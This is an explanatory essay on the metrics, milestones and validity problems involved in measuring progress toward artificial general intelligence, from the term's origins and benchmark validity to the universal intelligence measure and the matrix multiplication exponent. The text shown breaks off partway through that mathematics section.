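# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: metrics, milestones and their validity

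## What it means to measure progress toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers, companies and journalists judge how near it is by numbers and events such as exam scores, puzzle scores, the length of the jobs AI systems can finish, and victories over human champions. Many of the numbers have risen fast. Determining whether their rise shows that AGI is nearer requires a definition of AGI and some reason to connect each test to that definition.

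Public claims that AGI has arrived often come without a definition or a test. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

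### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins, with different definitions. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, to mean machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and to stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". This definition focused on replacing people. Such systems could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, and they would not have to be conscious.

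A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about broadly capable AI. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (August 2011) dates the suggestion to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts it in 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires AI systems to have some self-understanding and self-control, and to be able to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

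The name "artificial general intelligence" was also a protest, and it came into use years before the field had a way to measure progress toward that goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the name caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everybody else's research.

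### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by what would count as achieving AGI under each, and three of the resulting families matter most for the measures now in use.

Some definitions of AGI require a system to match human cognition. Burnell and colleagues require all the cognitive capabilities that people have, while Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility of a well-educated adult. Other definitions are based on learning, such as that of François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles. He defines AGI as a system that can learn an unfamiliar skill as efficiently as a person can. Economic definitions are based on work. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically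 valuable work".

Imagine an AI system that was trained on detailed records of nearly every occupation and now does most paid work better than the people who used to do it, but cannot learn after training. If it is taught a newly invented card game, it plays its hundredth hand as badly as its first, while a ten-year-old is winning by the twentieth. The system meets the economic definition of AGI but fails the learning definition, and it also fails the human-cognition definition because people learn and remember. If its makers then enabled it to learn after training, that would be enormous progress under the learning definition but almost none under the economic one, because the system was already doing most paid work.

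The choice of definition therefore determines which improvements count as progress and when AGI has been reached. Aguilera Briones writes that the competing proposals are "three quantities" and not three estimates of one. To test this, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the family based only on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under the economic family because there was too little evidence on how much labour AI had replaced. One person did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the result depends on the definition.

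People also disagree in this way about the same machines. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that AGI arrived with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is judging generality, while Bach is judging how efficiently a system learns. Generality is also separate from level of performance, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task and the early language models were general but barely articulate. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near to people using different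 definitions without distinguishing between them.

### A rising score and a nearer goal

A metric is a quantity tracked over time, such as a test score or an error rate. A milestone is an event, named in advance, that either happens or does not. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a milestone that is reached when a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. Until a milestone is reached, it gives no measure of how far away it is. Because a metric can be measured at any time, people are tempted to extrapolate its trend.

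Suppose a cyclist sets out from Paris for London. The distance left to London falls with every hour of riding, from about 340 kilometres to about 150, until the cyclist reaches the sea at Calais and can ride no further. Someone who had predicted an arrival time from the distance alone would have been wrong, even though every reading was accurate. The ride to Calais was still progress, because ferries leave from there, but recognising that requires knowledge of the rest of the route as well as the distance left.

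A rising test score is evidence that a goal is nearer only if there is reason to think the two will stay linked until the goal is reached. Sometimes the goal consists of the things counted, as when a translator has finished 600 of 1,000 pages. In other cases, the reason is a well-tested theory or a record of past cases in which the same measure predicted the same outcome. AGI has no such record, because researchers do not agree on even one example of it against which to check earlier scores.

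That makes percentages of progress toward AGI hard to interpret. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives put their progress toward AGI at 80%. The figure would have a plain meaning for the translator's pages, but for AGI it presupposes a scale with a defined endpoint and some way of comparing one part of it with another. The last fifth could hold most of the difficulty.

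### What makes a test valid

Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1950s, because they too study properties that can't be measured directly. They call these properties constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that an AI model's mathematical reasoning ability is a construct, unlike height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures.

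A test's construct validity depends on what its score is taken to show. The theory test for learner drivers, which has multiple-choice questions about road signs, stopping distances and rights of way, has good construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the rules. It has very little as a measure of whether someone can drive, because a person can answer every question correctly without ever having touched a steering wheel.

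Content validity is the degree to which a test covers what it is meant to measure. A driving theory test with forty questions on parking and none on motorways would have little content validity, however good each question was. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test, such as crashes in a driver's first two years on the road. Researchers have to track the drivers to measure it, because they can't determine it from the questions alone.

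Other checks compare a test's scores with scores on other tests. They should agree with scores on tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). If theory-test results correlated as strongly with reading speed as with knowledge of the rules, the test would partly be measuring reading.

A test score that predicts an ability in people can fail to predict it in machines. People who score well on a driving theory test may well drive carefully, since conscientious people tend to do both, but a chatbot can get full marks without being able to drive. Mitchell makes this point about AI results on the bar exam and other tests designed for people, arguing that a machine cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could.

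Researchers have to test predictive validity anew for AI, and the results can be disappointing. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their positions on LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Models with higher puzzle scores did not reliably rank higher. This is evidence against using the scores to pick a model that people will like. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores measure intelligence, because popularity may also be a poor measure of intelligence.

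### What happens as scores climb

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, can be informative when it is new and lose most of its value within months. The most obvious cause is saturation, which happens when the best systems get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer separates them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and describes that result as the ceiling. Even if a later model were far better at mathematics, its score could rise by at most two points.

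Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or close copies of them, so that its score reflects memory as well as skill. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites such a drop on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, as a likely sign of contamination. Developers need not have acted in bad faith, since the questions were on the open internet. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason.

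Scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, then compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, but much of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

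The right harness depends on what the tester wants to know. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system as people will use it. They concede that, awkwardly, the same model then counts as more intelligent in better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The term "human-level" leaves a similar choice unstated. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, so it depends on which people are tested. An AI's score may be higher than those of a random sample of adults but lower than those of specialists. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no such choice is canonical, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has fixed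 which tasks count or what resources to allow. This seems right as an objection to "human-level" as a mathematical definition. It is less damaging for measurement, because testers can report who the people were, what tools they had and how they did, and readers can then judge the comparison for themselves.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies several of these problems: once people make a measure into a target, it stops measuring well. If driving schools drill their pupils on the published question bank, theory scores will rise without anyone cheating, but the roads may be no safer. Bean and colleagues describe the same process in AI, without using Goodhart's name. Developers compete on a popular benchmark and keep the techniques that suit it, so over time the whole field adapts to the test. This can be harder to detect than leaked questions, because techniques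 that suit one type of question will also do well on new questions of that type.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To see how often benchmark developers address these issues, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, starting in 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, and ending in 2024. From 46,114 articles, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored.

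Of the articles, 78.2% defined their target, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that the field broadly accepts. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline.

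Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define what they want to measure, measure only that, and choose tasks that represent it. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the models' errors, and argue openly for the validity of the result. To illustrate the advice on choosing tasks, the review uses the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

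The review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately in the sample that two people coded. The review's percentages describe academic practice up to 2024 and can't be used to judge any particular measure of AGI.

### Four questions for any measure

Such a judgement requires examining the measure itself, mainly by asking four questions. The driving theory test, treated as a measure of progress toward safe driving, illustrates how to ask them.

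1. What links the measure to the goal? A driver who does not know what a sign means cannot obey it, so the link is real. It covers only part of driving.
2. Does anyone know where the finish line is? The pass mark is a finish line for the test. Safe driving has a rougher one, which insurers and road authorities can state in crashes per million kilometres.
3. Can people raise the measure without approaching the goal? Yes, by memorising the question bank.
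4. What outside evidence has anyone used to check it? The evidence to look for is the later crash records of people who passed with high and low marks, preferably in an analysis by someone other than the authority that sets the test.

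## OpenCog and the argument that partial progress cannot be measured

All four questions presuppose that a test could detect partial progress toward AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), who were trying to build an AGI, argued that perhaps no test could. Ben Goertzel, whose book had given the field its name, led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general intelligence out of several memory systems, each with its own learning process. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, he and Wigmore tried to explain why researchers could not agree on a test that a half-finished AGI would pass and an ordinary program would fail.

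### The argument

Tests for a finished AGI are fairly easy to name. A machine could fool judges in a text conversation (the Turing test), or it could enrol at a university and graduate under the same rules as everyone else. Researchers disagree about which goal matters most but broadly accept that such goals make sense. It is much harder to tell whether a system is 25 or 50 percent of the way there. Goertzel drew the same contrast three years earlier in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), where he proposed a set of preschool tests for AI systems with physical or simulated bodies.

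By 2011 Goertzel was less hopeful. He and Wigmore listed four tests that might mark intermediate progress: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each test, some researchers believed that only a system far along the road to AGI could pass, while others expected that a program built just for that test could pass it too. The only way to find out who was right was for many people to work hard on the test for a long time.

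The proposed explanation starts with cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In Goertzel and Wigmore's example, AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They did not believe in a literal list of ten, and they thought the same pattern could appear in a system with no separable parts.

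In a simple model of this example, each component has a level from 0 (missing) to 1 (complete), and the ability of the whole system is the product of the ten levels.

| Level of every component | Ability of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

A team could do a great deal of work to raise every component from 0.5 to 0.7, and the system would still have only about 3% of its final ability. Raising every component from 0.9 to 1.0 adds almost two-thirds of the total. If nine components are perfect and the tenth is missing, ability is zero. This is more extreme than the original example, in which eight components out of ten still achieve something, but in both cases most of the gain comes at the end.

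Synergy alone does not make progress unmeasurable, because someone who knew the ten components could test each one separately and see the values in the left-hand column of the table rise. In practice, testing components separately is hard even with people. A commenter on the post who worked in neuropsychological assessment explained that tests can reliably show that a brain-injured patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on so many processes that it is hard to tell which one the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would isolate the processes better, but they are also the tasks that narrow programs do best.

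That problem leads to the second and stronger hypothesis, which Goertzel and Wigmore call "tricky" cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, there is a program that is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better than those six could. A component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more flexibility than one that works alone, so it is probably harder to build. At OpenCog, they had found that fitting a process into the larger system usually took more work than building a similar process for use on its own. If they are right, an engineer who wants a high score on story questions would do better to build the simpler program than six of the ten components.

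It follows that an incomplete AGI will lose to narrow programs on every test along the way, and that its poor results may not mean its builders have taken the wrong approach. Similarly, two-thirds of a human brain might not be very useful. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore advised that "one shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They acknowledged that they had proved nothing and were offering a plausible explanation.

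### What the argument costs

This advice protects a failing project as well as a sound one. Suppose that one AGI project in ten is sound, and that 95% of sound projects and 99% of doomed ones produce weak early results. An investor who sees weak results should then lower their estimate of the chance that the project is sound from 10% to about 9.6%, and so would learn almost nothing from years of disappointing demonstrations.

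Goertzel and Wigmore expected some suspicion on this point and insisted that they would love to have a rigorous test, especially to convince funders. In the comments, Goertzel added that developers can measure progress within a particular approach if they already have confidence in it. This is reasonable guidance for an engineer deciding what to fix next, but it does little to help an outsider judge whether the approach deserves any confidence.

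In the same discussion, Goertzel accepted that his argument, which works best against single, published tests, might not apply to a broader one. He thought averaging scores on many narrow tasks would not help, because a collection of specialised programs would win. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, suggested requiring each system to show a history of learning its skills, but Goertzel replied that programmers could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. He was more positive about giving systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks, which might prevent both kinds of gaming.

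He predicted that even on the broader test, most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, and that their abilities would then jump. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment". If he was right, the test could show that the jump had happened but would give little warning of it.

### The first-step fallacy

An older objection dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI optimists of a "first-step fallacy" because they treated a limited early success as evidence that more of the same would eventually produce AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was still making the same charge in 2012. He compared the optimists to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Dreyfus also doubted that AI was possible at all, and if it is not, it makes no sense to speak of incremental progress toward it.

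*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a success that invites this mistake. In 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it stumbled over a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Adapting its technology to insurance or call centres would have required substantial reprogramming, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person who needs to learn a new kind of task.

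Anyone who fully accepted both arguments would have to ignore every result before the final goal, since neither weak results nor strong ones would be evidence of whether a project will succeed. That conclusion goes too far, because knowledge of the remaining steps can fill the gap Bar-Hillel identified in the inference, as knowledge of the remaining route could for the cyclist bound for London.

### The 2012 roadmap

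Goertzel had not given up on intermediate tests. He was one of the twelve authors of the article by Adams and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They took their destination from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, who had proposed general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Between a newborn's abilities and that goal they placed a series of "scenarios", each combining an environment with tasks to perform in it:

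- **Video games.** The system learns a wide range of games from picture, sound and score alone, including games its developers have never seen.
- **Preschool.** A robot or virtual agent shows abilities like a young child's while playing with blocks and balls and talking with people.
- **Reading.** The system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the assessments that children take.
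- **Stories and scenes.** It watches a film and retells it in words, or reads a story and retells it as a film.
- **School.** It joins a real high school class as an avatar on a screen and keeps up with the other students.
- **Coffee.** A robot knocks at the door of a strange house, explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

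The group also listed fourteen areas of human competence, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and proposed a rough scale based on them. If a system did well in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the areas, its creators could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues added that this was not a rigorous way to calculate a percentage.

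They also saw that a developer could cheat by writing a separate program for each task and adding a switch to choose between them, which they called the "big switch statement" approach. They answered that many of the tasks require learning, so the separate programs would themselves have to be capable learners. That makes cheating harder but does not rule it out.

A more serious weakness is that an architecture meeting some of the requirements for AGI might not be extendable to meet the rest, a warning the roadmap quotes from the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. This is the first-step fallacy in engineering terms. Adams and colleagues left the problem to individual research groups, but the claim that 50% of the areas amounts to very substantial progress depends on such an architecture being extendable.

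The roadmap also fits poorly with the argument from synergy. Under the product formula, when a system reaches 25% of full ability, its components are already at about 87% of theirs. The system would score near the bottom of the scale for most of the project, and its builders would be close to finishing by the time they could claim "interesting" progress.

### A reply from theory: universal intelligence

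Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, took a different approach with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Having surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions.
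- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
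- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the weighted sum of its rewards over all the environments.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but nobody would accept 58 in an intelligence test.

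If the definition is sound, it answers much of the 2011 argument. A narrow program gains little by excelling at one task, because that task is one term in an infinite sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked. Giving the learner a longer memory raises its score, and letting it plan a step ahead raises it again. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) argues that a continuous score of this kind shows incremental progress better than the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails.

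Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment, so Legg and Veness approximated it. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. An agent's score was its average reward across these environments. Shorter programs were sampled more often, which gave simpler environments more weight. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long and arranged the rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

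Goertzel objected to this whole approach on a mailing list and reposted his objection under the 2011 article. There are many ways to weight the tests, and different AGI systems will come out ahead under different weightings. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on language tasks and 0.3 on navigation, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. If language counts three times as much as navigation, the first system wins by 0.75 to 0.53. If the weights are reversed, the second wins by 0.58 to 0.45.

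The weights in universal intelligence depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness acknowledged that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They expected the choice of machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how much the choice of reference machine can matter in the worst case. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score under the original definition, but a different reference machine can push its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any agent that a computer can run can likewise be brought arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof puts nearly all the weight on an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once an agent departs from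 one chosen pattern of behaviour, however silly the pattern. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective".

Their reference machines are contrived, so the proof does not show that two sensible machines would score real systems very differently. It does show that the choice of machine must be justified, and they knew of no natural choice. Other critics object to the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

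The lack of a human reference point matters at least as much for measuring progress toward AGI. AIXI has the highest score on the scale in *Universal Intelligence*, but Legg and Hutter conceded that they did not know how well a person would score, since human brains specialise in information from human senses.

### What became of OpenCog and the four tests

OpenCog's published roadmap gave 2019 to 2021 as the date for full human-level AGI, but the project did not achieve it. *From here to AGI*, a later roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, described complex AGI architectures as still "partially implemented and inadequately tested". OpenCog's developers eventually started over with a redesigned system, Hyperon. The 2011 argument gives no way to tell whether the original design was unsound or merely unfinished, because even a sound design would have had less than 1% of its final ability with every component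 at 0.6.

In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Paradice reviewed the roadmap from the Tennessee workshop. Video games, reading and grade-school tasks made up more than half of the roadmap, and they found that some of the decade's most impressive advances had come in these areas. They still called the amount of "true progress" debatable. Game-playing systems of that period usually had to train at length on each new game, so their mastery of many games was little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

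Language models can now answer questions about a story's plot, motives and themes, and models that accept images can follow a picture book. The story test and the reading curriculum no longer look like serious obstacles, although a model would need to be given the whole curriculum and the children's assessments to pass formally. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that models can now do well on unfamiliar games too. No robot is widely recognised as having passed the full coffee test, which requires dexterity as well as language.

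This record fits poorly with the argument that narrow programs would always do better than an incomplete AGI. Language models displaced earlier specialised reading programs, even though nobody designed the models specifically to answer questions about stories or assembled them from the cooperating components that OpenCog's designers had in mind. Someone defending the argument could reply that a language model is a large collection of narrow skills, or that it has already passed the critical level of completeness. These replies have opposite implications for how near AGI is, and the 2011 argument gives no way to choose between them.

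Goertzel also underestimated text compression as a measure of progress. When a commenter asked about the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text into the smallest possible file, he replied that contestants would make modest gains by tweaking the statistics of existing compressors, which would not lead anywhere interesting. He may have been right about the contest entries of 2011. But compressing text well is nearly the same mathematical problem as predicting it well, which is what developers train language models to do, and better prediction has led much further than he expected.

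His forecast of a sudden jump looks better now that scores on unfamiliar games have risen steeply. The rise is weak evidence for synergy, though, because a test that gives credit only for complete solutions can show a jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

### The view that language models have made no real progress

Some sceptics do not accept any of this as progress toward AGI. In their view, AGI depends on six unsolved research problems, and language models have not advanced any of them. One is hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. Making a sandwich, for example, includes fetching bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Another is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its training ends. The rest are learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with situations unlike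 the training data, and reliability.

These sceptics would track progress toward AGI by following research on each problem and judging it qualitatively. They think a bad metric is worse than none, because someone who measured happiness by counting smiles, for example, would understand it less well than before.

It is hard to argue that AI has made no progress in handling unfamiliar situations. Sceptics used to cite language models' near-zero scores on simple novel puzzles as evidence that the models lacked this ability. If those scores counted as evidence, then high scores on unfamiliar games should count as evidence that models have gained some of it. The usual response is that a game is still a narrow task, and that the ratings of Go programs soared in the 2010s without bringing AGI. This is a good reason not to treat one score as a measure of every ability, but it doesn't show that there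 has been no progress, because the Go programs had trained on the game they were playing.

People who design tests to expose the weaknesses of AI choose tasks that current models fail. Because of this selection effect, a low score when a test first appears is weak evidence of how fast models are improving.

The evidence on learning from few examples is mixed. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize found Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline in unfamiliar games, but Astra had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The sceptics have a stronger case on continual learning, because a model that keeps notes during a game has not permanently learned anything from playing it.

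Like the ten components, their list is a plausible inventory that nobody has shown to be complete, or even necessary. But it does name its parts, and some of them are measurable. For example, anyone who can run a job enough times can distinguish a system that fails once in ten attempts from one that fails once in a thousand.

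## How mathematicians judge progress on an unsolved problem

Nobody can yet compare a measure of progress toward AGI with the real distance to it, but such comparisons are now possible for some problems in mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems and the people working with them settled several problems on which mathematicians had measured progress for decades, so anyone can check those measures against the answers.

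### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method computes each entry of the product from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. For two n-by-n matrices, this takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices therefore takes eight.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method multiplies sums and differences of entries, and the unwanted terms cancel. If the entries of the two matrices are $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$, the top right entry of the product is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Strassen gets it by adding two products:

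$$a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}) + (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

The two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave the right answer. This takes two multiplications, as before, but each product is also used to compute another entry. Reusing products in this way makes seven enough for all four entries.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the entries can be matrices themselves. As the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained to Quanta Magazine (2024), a fast method for small matrices also gives a fast method for large ones. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix splits into four blocks of 512 by 512, each block splits into four more, and so on for ten rounds. The textbook method uses 8¹⁰ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion, while Strassen's uses 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, his method takes about $n^{\log_2 7}$ operations, or roughly $n^{2.807}$.

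The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The smallest power that any method can achieve, up to an arbitrarily small margin, is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega). It cannot be less than 2, since any method has to produce n² entries. Researchers measured progress by the upper bounds they proved on ω. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives most of the history in this table, and the last two columns show how far each bound had moved from 3 toward two possible endpoints.

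| Year | Upper bound on ω | Share of the way to 2 | Share of the way to 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1969 (Strassen) | 2.807 | 19% | 26% |
| 1990 (Coppersmith and Winograd) | 2.376 | 62% | 83% |
| 2014 (Le Gall) | 2.37286 | 63% | 84% |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 63% | 84% |
| September 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.258 | 74% | 99% |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 | 75% | 100% |

Until 2026 most people would have used the column for 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology admitted to Quanta Magazine (2021) that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart here: "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2, though he knew of no strong argument for or against it.

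The true answer is 9/4, so by 2024 the record had covered 84% of the distance. Researchers who expected 2 would have put it at 63%, because the percentage depends on the endpoint, which they had to guess. Every bound in the table is still correct, whereas an AI test score can lose its meaning once the questions leak.

The pace of improvement was no better a guide. Between 1990 and 2024 the bound fell by less than 0.005, and at that rate the remaining 0.12 would have taken more than 800 years.

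### Proofs that a method will fail

Nearly all the gains after 1990 came from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. Researchers start from an identity that computes several small matrix products together using few multiplications. They combine many copies of it and set some of the variables to zero, which leaves separate matrix multiplications. The best known starting identity was the one Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used for their 1990 record. Later records came from combining more copies of it and analysing the result more cleverly.

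A barrier result is a mathematical proof that a given class of methods cannot reach a given goal. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved one for the laser method. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the standard analysis of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity cannot give a bound below 2.3725, and broad generalisations of it cannot go below about 2.3078. Le Gall had set the record of 2.37286 a year earlier, so the standard analysis could lower the record by no more than 0.0004. Researchers later got just below 2.3725 by treating parts of the identity unequally, but have not come near 2.3078.

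Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams then defined a much wider class, the "universal method", which includes every way researchers had used to turn a starting identity into matrix multiplications. Alman (2021) proved that even this method cannot get below about 2.168 when applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd identity. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2021), in *Barriers for Fast Matrix Multiplication from Irreversibility*, found a more general reason for such limits. Methods of this kind convert ordinary multiplications into an intermediate identity, and then into matrix multiplication. If converting to the intermediate identity and back always loses something, as changing pounds into euros and back does, no method that uses that identity can reach 2.

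These proofs showed that the existing methods could not reach 2, which researchers could not have learned from the record alone. Anyone who knew the 2015 result could tell that another improvement in the fourth decimal place was not a step toward 2.

A barrier does not show what the true value is, however. The limit of 2.3078 was above the true value, so that family of methods could never have reached it. The limit of 2.168 was below the true value, so it did not rule out an exponent of 2.2, even though that exponent is impossible.

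### How the answer turned out to be 9/4

The new upper bound came from a different starting point, multiplying polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2z + z²). OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm, but Rafael Pass then gave an explicit one.

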